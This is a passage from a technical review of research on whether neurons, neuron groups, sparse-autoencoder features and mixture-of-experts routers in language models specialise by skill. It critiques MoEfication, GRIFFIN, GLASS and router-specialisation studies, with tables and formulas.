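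This comparison is better in that it keeps the tokens the same while changing the context, but it also changes their positions. A token given to the model alone is always the first in its text, and Cetin and colleagues found that the first few tokens activate unusually many neurons, whatever they are. Feeding the model the same 16 tokens after several different passages would avoid this problem.

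Some neurons fire more often than others, but this does not mean that a fixed core is always active. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) set small activations to zero and counted the units that remained active on every token of a text. The share of such units fell exponentially as the text grew longer. This criterion is strict, because a neuron with a 91% chance of firing on each token, independently of other tokens, has about a 1% chance of firing on 50 in a row. It would soon drop out of the count despite being active on most tokens.

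### From the prompt to the continuation

If firing patterns persist, the neurons that are active while a model processes a prompt should also be useful when it generates the continuation. Dong, Chen and Chi (2024), in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, used this idea to make models faster. They had noticed that in models such as Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the neurons with relatively large activations tend to be the same for all tokens of a text, a pattern they called flocking.

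Their method, GRIFFIN, runs the full model on the prompt and rescales each token's vector of activations to length 1, so that no token dominates. If z̄ₜᵢ is the rescaled activation of neuron i on token t, the neuron's score is

sᵢ = √(Σₜ z̄ₜᵢ²)

The model then generates the whole continuation using only the highest-scoring neurons, usually half of each layer. This is a harder test than Liu and colleagues' because the set of neurons stays fixed instead of changing with every token.

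The models lost little performance. Gemma 7B's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, fell from 79.0 to 78.5. The score fell to 2.9 when Dong and colleagues instead kept the neurons with the largest weights, which can be chosen without seeing the text.

That comparison does not control for base rates, because neurons with large weights are not necessarily the ones that are usually most active. Two other results come closer to doing so. Dong and colleagues measured how much the highest-scoring neurons for different WikiText passages overlapped, and found little overlap in most layers unless the sets were large. If base rates alone determined the scores, different passages should have produced nearly the same set.

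They also compared each prompt's own neurons with a fixed set, chosen by combining the neurons' scores from every prompt in a dataset. They tested both on XSum, where the model summarizes news articles in one sentence. The scores below measure how many words the model's summary shares with a reference summary. Every version except the full model uses half of the neurons when writing.

| Neurons used for the summary | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
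|---|---|---|
| All (full model) | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| Chosen from the prompt itself | 24.8 | 25.9 |
| Chosen from all prompts in the dataset | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Chosen from one example shared by all prompts | 21.1 | 19.8 |

The fixed set retained about 85% of the full model's score, so neurons that are generally useful for this kind of text account for much of GRIFFIN's success. Neurons selected using the prompt did better, particularly in Gemma, and base rates cannot explain that improvement.

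Flocking does not require meaningful text. When Dong and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a WikiText passage with its tokens shuffled, and then tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, flocking persisted and looked perhaps even more consistent. They suggest that something in natural language makes activations more varied. A random sequence has no topic or task to keep the same neurons active, so at least some of the consistency must have another source, such as some neurons firing more often than others regardless of input. However, this was a visual comparison of three sequences in one layer.

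Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues (2025) compared the prompt and base rates most directly in *GLASS*. They tried to predict which half of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B would be most active during the continuation of a WikiText passage, ranking neurons by activity in the prompt, average activity in a separate set of WikiText passages, or a combination of the two rankings.

The overlap measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of equal size that share a fraction q of their members, it equals q/(2 − q). The last column of the table gives the share of the most active neurons that each method found, estimated with this formula.

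| How the neurons were chosen | Jaccard similarity | Most active neurons found |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 0.333 | 50% |
| Average activity in other passages | 0.510 | 68% |
| Activity in the prompt | 0.527 | 69% |
| Both combined | 0.604 | 75% |

The beginning of a passage predicted which neurons would be active in the rest of it only slightly better than the average of unrelated passages did. Base rates alone could therefore produce nearly all of the strong persistence seen in the prompt's result. Combining the prompt's ranking with the base rates raised the share from 68% to 75%, so the particular text did affect which neurons were active. The true effect may be larger, because a prompt is a small sample and averaging two rankings is a crude way to combine them.

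The effect of the prompt also varied between models. In another experiment, Sattarifard and colleagues used short instructions with long answers and measured how well a model with half its neurons predicted the full model's answer. Neurons chosen from the prompt gave better predictions than a fixed set in Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, but the fixed set was better in Llama 3 8B. Combining the two worked best in all three models. The experiment favoured fixed sets, since a short prompt contains little evidence about which neurons will matter for the answer. Dong and colleagues also found that GRIFFIN came closer to the full model with longer prompts and shorter continuations.

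A neuron's base rate depends on the kind of text used to measure it. For this experiment, Sattarifard and colleagues estimated each neuron's general importance from text that the model wrote with no prompt. For Qwen2.5 7B, using this estimate raised perplexity by about 9% compared with using the prompt alone. They suspect the cause was language, because Qwen tends to write in Chinese without a prompt and the test was in English. A neuron that is usually active in Chinese text may be much less active in English, so a base rate measured on a mixture of languages would hide an effect of context. Similarly, averages from WikiText describe neurons' activity in encyclopedia articles and may not apply to code or conversation.

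The XSum results suggest that a shared task is not enough to determine which neurons a model needs, although none of these experiments varied the task while keeping the text the same. Every prompt asked for the same kind of summary, and the shared example was an article with its summary. If the task determined which neurons were needed, neurons chosen from the example should have worked about as well as those chosen from the whole prompt. They did much worse, by 3.7 points in Llama 2 7B and 6.1 in Gemma 7B. Part of the difference may be noise, since one example is a small sample. The rest must come from the article being summarized, perhaps its topic or vocabulary.

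## Whether neurons that fire together form functional groups

If a skill had its own neurons, the model would use them together, so they would tend to fire on the same tokens. Researchers have therefore looked for groups of neurons with high co-activation, the tendency to fire together. Such groups are easy to find, but they need not correspond to skills. In network B of the eight-neuron example, neurons 1 and 2 always fire together because both respond to digits, yet B has no neurons for arithmetic.

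### Splitting a trained layer into groups

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) turned ordinary T5 models into mixture-of-experts models without changing their weights. They started with models they had already fine-tuned on a single task, then converted each feedforward layer in three steps.

First, they built a graph in which every neuron is a node. The edge between neurons n and m has the weight

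co-activation(n, m) = Σₓ hₙ(x) hₘ(x)

where hₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and the sum covers the inputs from the task's training data on which both neurons fire.

Second, they split the graph into groups of 32 neurons, keeping the total weight of the edges between groups as small as possible. The algorithm merges strongly linked neurons into larger nodes and repeatedly divides this smaller graph in two. It then restores the original neurons and swaps them between groups wherever a swap reduces that total weight. A layer of T5-Large has 4,096 neurons, so it is split into 128 groups.

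Third, they trained a selector for each layer, a small network that receives the token's vector and predicts the sum of the positive activations in each group. The layer then computes only the groups with the highest predicted sums.

Using all the groups would reproduce the original layer exactly. Selecting groups that contained 10–30% of the feedforward parameters preserved over 95% of the models' performance. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, kept nearly 98% of its performance on two of three tests with 10% of its neurons, while the smallest needed 30–40% to do the same. Zhang and colleagues concluded that pretrained transformers learn functional partitions in their feedforward layers.

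### Random groups as a baseline

A comparison in the same paper weakens this conclusion. Zhang and colleagues also split the layers of T5-Large into groups by keeping the neurons in their original order, which is arbitrary. They then selected 20% of the groups for each input in several ways. An ideal selector computes every neuron first and keeps the groups with the largest total activation. A one-neuron selector picks a random neuron from each group and compares its input weights with the token's vector. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 (judging whether film reviews are positive), MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and RACE (reading comprehension questions from exams).

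| Groups | Selector | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Co-activation | ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random | trained | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Co-activation | trained | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | one neuron | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Co-activation | one neuron | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

With the ideal selector, random groups of neurons scored within 2 points of co-activation groups on every test, so high performance with a fifth of the neurons is not evidence that the layer has functional parts.

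Random groups succeed because so few of the model's neurons fire. On SST-2, about 2.5% of T5-Large's neurons fire on average, or 102 per layer. If neurons that fire together shared groups perfectly, these would fit into 4 of the 128 groups. The experiment allowed the selector about 26 groups. If the 102 active neurons were scattered at random, about 44% of the groups would contain none, and the 26 fullest groups would contain slightly more than half of the active neurons. The ideal selector captures an even larger share of the total activation because it favours the groups with the most strongly firing neurons. Allowing fewer groups would have tested the grouping more strictly.

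The difference was larger with the other selectors. Co-activation groups scored 1.3 to 4 points higher than random ones with the trained selector, and 19 to 32 points higher with the one-neuron selector. One neuron's input weights are evidently useful for predicting when the rest of its group will fire only if the neurons are grouped by co-activation rather than at random.

The neurons in each co-activation group thus respond to similar inputs. But the experiment could not have shown that different groups specialize in different skills, because each model performed only one task and its co-activation graph came from that task's data. In the model that classified sentiment, for example, any differences between groups were differences within that task.

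Random splitting has also worked well in other models. According to *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025), Zhu and colleagues compared several ways to turn a LLaMA model into a mixture of experts and found that random groups of equal size worked best. But they trained the model further after splitting it, so its neurons could adapt to their new groups.

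### Sparse inputs as an alternative explanation

A layer may also resemble a mixture of experts because of the vectors it receives. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) trained new networks to imitate the middle feedforward layers of three small language models. Some were ordinary feedforward layers, and others were mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 experts. On the vectors that the original layers receive when the models process Wikipedia text, the mixtures matched the original layers' output with fewer active neurons than the ordinary layers needed. On random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, the mixtures had no significant advantage.

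Boix-Adsera's explanation is that a token's vector is approximately a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. As an extreme case, suppose a layer only has to copy its input, and each input is one of d vectors at right angles to one another. A mixture of d experts with one neuron each can do this perfectly using one expert at a time, whereas an ordinary layer needs at least d neurons. If the inputs are instead normally distributed in all d dimensions, Boix-Adsera proves that no mixture with fewer than d/2 active neurons can copy them accurately, unless the number of possible combinations of experts is enormous.

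Copying is a single function that involves no skills, yet it divides neatly among experts when the inputs are sparse. A layer can therefore resemble a mixture of experts entirely because of the structure of its inputs. That structure could include tasks, since a direction in the dictionary might represent "this is arithmetic", but it could equally consist of words and phrases.

### Frequently used groups

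Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the selector selected each group. In the smallest T5 model, they selected 20% of the groups on SST-2, so each group would have been used on 20% of inputs if use were even. Some groups were used on more than 80% of inputs, and others on less than 10%. In the last layer of the encoder, inputs that activated a rarely used group were much more similar to one another than to the inputs of other groups. This was not true of the most used groups.

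Zhang and colleagues distinguish general groups, which work on most inputs, from input-specific groups, which they think may serve particular domains or tasks. The similarity measure cannot confirm that input-specific groups serve domains or tasks, because it compares the vectors of inputs, and two occurrences of the same word also have similar vectors. In addition, all the inputs came from one task.

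The general groups may partly result from how the graph weights its edges, because the formula does not correct for how often each neuron fires. Suppose two neurons fire independently, each on 40% of 10,000 tokens. They fire together on about 1,600 tokens. Two other neurons each fire on 1% of the tokens, always together, so they coincide on only 100. If all activations have the same size, the unrelated pair's edge is 16 times as heavy as the matched pair's. The algorithm will then tend to group frequently active neurons together, regardless of their function.

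One remedy is to separate these neurons first. *ExpertWeaver* (2026), which splits the gated layers of more recent models, places the neurons with the highest average activation in shared experts that process every token. It then groups the remaining neurons by their activation patterns.

### Testing groups for functions

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether neurons with similar functions belong to the same groups. They used the MoEfication method to assign the neurons of each T5 encoder layer to 16 groups without changing the model. They also studied Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model.

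They defined 576 sub-functions, each of which requires telling positive from negative examples:

- 529 concern meaning, such as which of two senses a word has in a sentence.
- 39 concern knowledge. Each covers one relation, such as a country's capital, and the negative examples are facts with one of the two names replaced.
- 8 concern tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether two questions mean the same thing.

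For each neuron and sub-function, Zhang and colleagues ranked the texts by the neuron's highest activation and computed the average precision. To do this, they took the share of positives among the texts up to and including each positive example, then averaged these shares. If the positives among four texts rank first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83. They repeated this with the ranking reversed, in case a neuron responds to the negative examples, and kept the higher score. A score of 0.5 means the neuron does not help distinguish positive from negative examples, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

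They then took the top 1% of neurons in a layer for each sub-function and asked whether some groups contained more of them than chance would explain. If a layer has N neurons, k of them are in the top 1%, and each group has g neurons, the probability that a given group contains exactly j of the k is

P(j) = C(k, j) C(N − k, g − j) / C(N, g)

If neurons were assigned to groups at random, the number of top neurons in a group would follow the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back. In a layer with 3,072 neurons and 16 groups of 192, the top 1% is 31 neurons, so a group would contain 1.9 of them on average, or 15.5 in total over the eight task sub-functions. Zhang and colleagues called a group functional if the probability of a total at least as high as its own was below 0.001, which in this example requires a total of about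 29.

| Share of functional groups in T5 | Meaning | Knowledge | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained model, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained model, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the random groups passed the test for meaning, so the other results in this table need to be compared with that baseline. The test assumes that the top neurons for different sub-functions are independent, but the same neuron can be good at distinguishing the senses of many words. A random group that contains a few such neurons gets a high total.

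The evidence for functional grouping is therefore the difference between the last two rows. It is modest for meaning and large for tasks, with about two groups per layer instead of almost none. These functional groups contained 3.3 times as many top neurons for tasks as they would if those neurons were spread evenly.

This is better evidence than the performance of MoEfied models, but it is still evidence about selectivity. Neurons that respond to the same cue fire together, so they end up in the same group and get similar scores on every sub-function. Network B would pass such a test because its two digit neurons would both score highly for arithmetic and belong to the same group.

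### Overlap in untrained models

*Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) compared two ways of grouping neurons in Mistral 7B and a vision transformer. The first groups neurons with similar input weights, as one version of MoEfication does. The second selects the neurons whose activity on a certain type of text or image differs most from their usual activity. The two groupings matched more closely in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

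Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in untrained copies of both models. In the trained Mistral model, similar texts, such as medical abstracts and medical articles, shared many of their selected neurons, but the untrained copy showed part of the same pattern. They take this as a sign that training refines a structure present from the start.

A simpler explanation is that the pattern comes from the text. An untrained model has no medical knowledge, but medical abstracts and articles share many words, and the same word produces similar activations even when the weights are random. But with training, overlap between unrelated texts mostly fell, while overlap between closely related texts stayed the same or rose.

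In *Emergent Modularity*, by contrast, the top neurons for different sub-functions in untrained models overlapped only as much as chance would predict. Its positive and negative examples often share much of their vocabulary, which probably gives an untrained model less to distinguish them by. This makes the paper's results for trained models harder to explain by vocabulary alone.

### Modules that must not overlap

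Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, wanted modules without overlap. These are the modules with labels such as programming and translation. Their method divides the neurons of Qwen2.5 models and a collection of texts into K matching sets at the same time. It averages the size of each neuron's activation over a text, puts all neurons on the same scale, and then maximizes

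L = ξ × B

where ξ is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module, and B is a score that rises when the modules have similar sizes. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to whichever module increases L most, then does the same for the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

The method assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so it would return K separate modules from any model, even one whose neurons each contribute to many functions. A chart by Yu and colleagues shows that each module is much more active on its own texts than on others, but this is the quantity the algorithm maximizes.

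A better test is whether a simple classifier can identify a new text's category from the modules' average activations. With 20 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was 82% accurate, compared with 79% for modules from k-means, a standard clustering method. However, the categories include mathematics, coding and translation, which are easy to recognize from symbols and vocabulary. Yu and colleagues did not test whether disabling a module affects the corresponding ability.

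### Disturbing functional groups

In *Emergent Modularity*, Zhang and colleagues divided the neurons in each of T5's last four encoder layers into 96 groups and ranked the groups by how well their neurons predicted the answers in four tasks. They then intervened by adding random noise to the activations of the highest-ranked groups. Disturbing 10% of the groups in these layers, about 3% of the groups in the whole model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and brought it close to the level of guessing.

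The groups were clearly important, but performance also fell on five tasks that Zhang and colleagues had not used to choose them, including answering yes-or-no questions. They regard this as a sign that the groups' importance generalizes. It is also evidence against skills having separate neurons, because removing a group impairs many tasks at once. All nine tasks involve classifying or answering questions about short texts, so the experiment does not show whether a different kind of ability would have survived.

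Disturbing whole groups did more harm than disturbing the same number of individually high-scoring neurons once the share disturbed exceeded 6%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the neurons in a group cooperate, but redundancy would have the same effect. If several neurons in a group do nearly the same work, disturbing only the best neuron from each of many groups leaves its substitutes intact, while disturbing a whole group disturbs the substitutes too.

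One experiment restricted the last four layers of Switch Transformer to functional experts, or to the same number of other experts, and trained the model on 128 examples of each task.

| Experts available | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 73.23 |
| Only non-functional | 72.78 |
| Only functional | 74.45 |

Removing the functional experts lowered the score by less than half a point. Each figure is the average of eight runs, and results on individual tasks had standard deviations of up to 4 points across runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between the first two rows is about 0.4 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The 1.7-point difference between the last two rows is much less likely to be due to chance. On two of the seven tasks, judging grammar and matching questions to answers, the model did better without the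 functional experts than with them. The extra training may also have allowed other experts to take over their functions.

### When groups form during training

To see when groups appear, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. They ranked groups and neurons by their scores on each sub-function and correlated the rankings from consecutive copies. Group rankings had largely settled after about 15% of training, and neuron rankings after about 75%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers first build a coarse modular structure and then refine the functions of individual neurons.

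Averages are usually steadier than the values that go into them, so the rankings of groups should settle sooner anyway. Zhang and colleagues checked this with random groups, whose rankings settled more slowly than those of the real groups. But this comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because averaging affects real and random groups differently.

For example, suppose a neuron's score has a lasting part, which all members of its real group share, and a temporary part of equal variance, which is independent for each neuron and each saved copy. Single neurons' scores then have a correlation of 0.5 between two copies. In a real group of 16, averaging leaves the lasting part intact and divides the variance of the temporary part by 16, so the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 1/16) ≈ 0.94. In a random group, the members' lasting parts differ, so averaging divides both variances by 16 and the correlation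 stays at 0.5. The real groups look far more stable, although no neuron is learned earlier or later than any other.

The T5 groups also came from the final model, so the analysis follows neurons that ended up similar. It does not show that they became similar because training started with groups.

Zhang and colleagues mention several limits. Real modules might differ in size or contain smaller modules, which their equal-sized groups cannot represent. Their three kinds of function overlap, leave out others such as syntax, and may not match how functions are divided inside a transformer. Some neurons scored highly for both knowledge and tasks. Their method of splitting dense models applies only to models that use ReLU.

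### Neurons that affect the same prediction

Two neurons can fire together even if only one of them influences what the model predicts. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, therefore grouped neurons by their influence. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron affected the prediction of the next token:

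aⱼ = |hⱼ × ∂ log p/∂hⱼ|

Here hⱼ is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The derivative measures how sensitive log p is to the activation, so a neuron scores highly only if it is active and the prediction depends on it.

Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together much more often than expected from their individual frequencies. This corrects the problem with frequent neurons in the MoEfication graph. In the example with 10,000 tokens, the independent pair appears together exactly as often as expected and gets no link, while the matched pair appears together 100 times, compared with once expected by chance. An algorithm then divided the graph into groups, which they call communities.

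They tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. A community had to be necessary, meaning that removing it changed the prediction substantially, and sufficient, meaning that the prediction survived when only the community and a few always-active neurons remained in the layers tested. They measured change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Removing the community had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7, which is roughly the divergence when a token's probability falls from 100% to 50%. Removing the rest of the neurons in those layers, except the always-active ones, could cause a divergence of at most 0.2.

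For 10.3% of the prompts, a community of at most 128 neurons passed these tests in at least one layer. In a smaller comparison with about 850,000 test prompts, Shilov and colleagues also randomly swapped neurons between communities and tried other ways of scoring neurons.

| How the groups were formed | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation and influence | 9.9% |
| Influence alone | 6.3% |
| Activation alone (three versions) | 2.5–2.7% |
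| Neurons exchanged at random | 2.9% |

Groups based on activation alone did no better than shuffled ones, which is the most direct evidence against treating co-activation as a sign of shared function. This comparison considered only the five most active neurons per layer, while MoEfication used different models and grouped every neuron in a layer, so the result does not test MoEfication itself. But it shows that the neurons that fire most strongly together are often not the ones that jointly determine a prediction.

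One community of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the predictions greatly, with a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping these six and four always-active neurons, and removing the other 86,000 or so in those layers, gave a median divergence of only 0.053. Yet removing any one of the six had almost no effect, because the others compensated. The same kind of redundancy could explain why disturbing whole groups in T5 did more damage than disturbing scattered neurons. But a community that copies names from earlier in the text lacked this redundancy, and removing one neuron was enough to destroy the effect.

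Most communities have functions much narrower than a skill. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify those from one setting of the algorithm.

| Function | Share of communities | Share of covered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
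| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |

At this setting, communities covered 5.7% of all prompts, so the retrieval and computation communities covered less than 0.2%, even though a quarter of the prompts came from mathematical text.

A few of these communities correspond more closely to a skill. One community of 42 neurons in four layers supports multiplication and division in direct calculations such as "2*8=", in finding the prime factors of 799, and in converting 112 kilometres to miles. These prompts have little wording in common, so the neurons can't be responding to a single phrase. This is some of the best evidence that a group of neurons can support the same computation in different contexts. But Shilov and colleagues tested each community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons was influential, and they did not measure how removing a community affects the model's other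 abilities.

The low coverage also has several possible causes. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it misses computations spread over several tokens. At each setting, it assigns a neuron to a single community, even if the neuron serves several. Common behaviours are easier to detect than rare ones. The method may therefore have missed small groups of neurons for other skills.

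### Modules of learned features

Some researchers group learned features instead of neurons. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a token's vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is a feature, and many features have a clearer meaning than most neurons.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that features that tend to occur in the same documents also point in similar directions. They form regions that the paper calls lobes, including one for code and mathematics. As with neurons, features may occur together because of shared vocabulary as well as shared functions.

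Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built modules from features and then manipulated them. They gave Google's small Gemma 2 2B model prompts such as a request for the capital of China. They kept the five most active features at each token in each layer and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. After discarding features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a module. They chose the relevant modules by hand, using different criteria for different tasks.

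A high correlation over a short prompt can mean very little. Two features that fire only on the word "China" in that prompt have a correlation of 1, whatever they do in other texts. The module for China may therefore begin with features that detect the word, and most country modules did start in the model's first layer. Modules for relations, such as "capital of", were mostly in later layers.

The interventions show that the modules still affect the model's answers. When Deng and colleagues switched off the module for China and strengthened the one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer.

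| Module exchanged | Country facts | Translating words | Changing verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (such as China) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (such as capital) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Using only the most influential feature of each module reduced success on country facts to 83%, 83% and 75%, so the modules contributed more than their strongest features did alone.

These modules mostly represent facts, words and languages. The method worked worst on the verb tasks, such as forming the past tense or an antonym, which are closer to general operations. Deng and colleagues also switched off one task's modules and measured accuracy on the other tasks, using questions that the full model always answered correctly. Without the modules for country facts, accuracy was still 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. Switching off the verb modules lowered accuracy to 73% on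 country facts and 64% on translation, nearly as low as the 63% on other verb questions.

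## What routers in mixture-of-experts models specialize in

The neurons in a mixture-of-experts model are already grouped into experts, and anyone running the model can record which experts process each token. In a dense model, researchers first have to choose a threshold to decide which neurons count as active and a clustering method to group neurons. If ordinary training organizes a network by skill, that organization should be easiest to see in mixture-of-experts models.

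For a token with vector h, the router multiplies h by a matrix P that has one row per expert, which gives each expert a score:

g = Ph

The layer then runs only the set S of the k experts with the highest scores:

MoE(h) = Σₑ∈S sₑ FFNₑ(h)

Here FFNₑ is expert e, and its weight sₑ depends on its score. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer, with 768 neurons per expert. It runs 8 experts per token, which is 6,144 of the layer's 98,304 neurons.

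Expert routing is only partly comparable to activation sparsity in dense models. A dense neuron's own input weights determine whether it fires, whereas a separate router with its own weights selects experts. The number of experts selected per token, k, is fixed before training, so the degree of routing sparsity is a design choice. Each expert also contains many neurons, so two tokens sent to the same expert can activate different neurons inside it.

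Developers often add a load-balancing loss too, which discourages the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. A common version is

L = E Σᵢ mᵢPᵢ

where E is the number of experts, mᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With 32 experts and one expert per token, L is 1 if the router uses all experts evenly and 32 if it sends every token to the same one with certainty. In a batch that contained only arithmetic, this loss would push the router to spread arithmetic over all 32 experts. It can therefore work directly against a division by skill, unless each batch mixes many kinds of text.

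Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* that a one-layer model can send each of several simple fact-recall tasks to its own expert. For the proof, they chose the model's weights directly rather than learning them through training. When they trained models on synthetic data, experts matched tasks much more clearly if the training objective explicitly rewarded that match.

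### Routing by token

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that the developers of Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, saw no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, offered the explanation that routers sort tokens regardless of what the text is about. They trained models with 32 experts per mixture-of-experts layer, two of which process each token. Books, code, encyclopedia articles and other sources used the experts in nearly equal proportions, and so did different programming languages. But individual tokens, such as "ed" and "an", each went mostly to the same few experts, even in very varied sentences.

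Similar tokens also shared experts. One expert's ten most common tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would". A third received much of the code and mathematics, which Xue and colleagues attribute to its preference for "=" and line breaks. As in network B of the eight-neuron example, this expert looks mathematical because of the symbols it receives. Different natural languages did use clearly different experts, but this could also be explained by tokens, since the languages have few tokens in common.

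Mixtral is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because Xue and colleagues found that its tokens had no fixed experts either. They did find fixed experts for tokens in DeepSeek-MoE, which, like OpenMoE, was trained from random weights. They suspect that Mixtral's developers made its experts from a trained dense model, which would have left the experts too similar to specialize clearly in anything.

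The plots in *OpenMoE* combine all the contexts in which a token appeared, and most cover a single layer. If a token uses four experts across all contexts but only two each time it appears, context could still determine which two.

### Context and the geometry of vectors

Later studies found that context does affect routing. Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, found this effect in Switch Transformer, mainly in the encoder. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text. The two occurrences shared most of their experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. The result was similar for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts. These are only two examples, but they test the effect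 of context directly because the tokens are held fixed.

In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in every layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256 experts per token. They had the model write 851 versions of a sorting program from one prompt, aligned them, and compared the experts used at matching positions. The table lists the approximate number of experts shared by two matching positions, calculated from Jaccard similarities, for pairs of programs that differ in substance as well as in comments and spacing.

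| Layer | Experts shared, same token | Experts shared, different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 6.6 of 8 | 1.5 of 8 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 26 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 38 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Average of all 40 layers | 5.2 | 2.4 |

In every layer, two occurrences of the same token share far more experts than two different tokens do. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that token identity dominates in the first layers and context in the middle ones, but their claim about the middle layers is therefore too strong. Context clearly has an effect, though. When a program split into two versions, occurrences of the same token shared about 5.9 experts just after the split and 3.6 after another 200 tokens. Since the token was the same in each pair, the change must come from the preceding text.

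The overlap between different tokens is harder to interpret. Two random sets of 8 experts from the 256 would share only 0.25 experts on average, and Hayashi and colleagues attribute the excess to the shared prompt. However, some experts are used often in all contexts. One expert in layer 14 processed 67% of all tokens, so two unrelated positions would both use it 45% of the time. That expert alone would add 0.45 to the average number of shared experts, more than the 0.25 expected from all 256 under random selection. Comparing programs with text from an unrelated prompt would show how much of the overlap comes from these frequently used experts.

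Wang and colleagues explain the role of context by the geometry of the vectors. For any two tokens,

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores and usually the same experts, apart from near-ties. Attention adds context to the vectors, so later routers respond to it. In five models, Wang and colleagues confirmed that similar vectors got similar scores, while different vectors could get either similar or different ones.

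They conclude that specialization comes from how the model arranges its vectors, not from the router. This is right, but it does not rule out specialization by skill. If a model gives all arithmetic tokens similar vectors, the same inequality implies that those tokens will share experts. The inequality also applies to the neurons of a dense layer.

Wang and colleagues' analysis of load balancing suggests why skills might not have their own experts. Suppose every vector in a batch is the sum of a shared part μ and an individual part. The shared part pushes all tokens towards the same experts, so a balanced router must give μ the same score for every expert, and μ then has no effect on their ranking. If a batch contains only one subject, that subject is part of μ, so balancing removes its effect on which experts the router chooses. Wang and colleagues think this could explain Qiu and colleagues'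 earlier finding that models lost their specialization by topic when developers balanced the load within small batches. The router in gpt-oss-20b did suppress the main shared direction. The router in Trinity Mini, whose developers balanced the load without an extra loss, did not, although the model's training also differed in other ways.

Wang and colleagues also ran three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 models wrote to 30 competition mathematics problems. They compared the experts that accounted for 80% of the routing for each solution. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts, as did one model's solutions to two different problems. The writing model's style evidently affects routing as much as the problem does. But every text was a mathematical solution, so the test can't show whether mathematics as a whole uses different experts from, say,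 translation.

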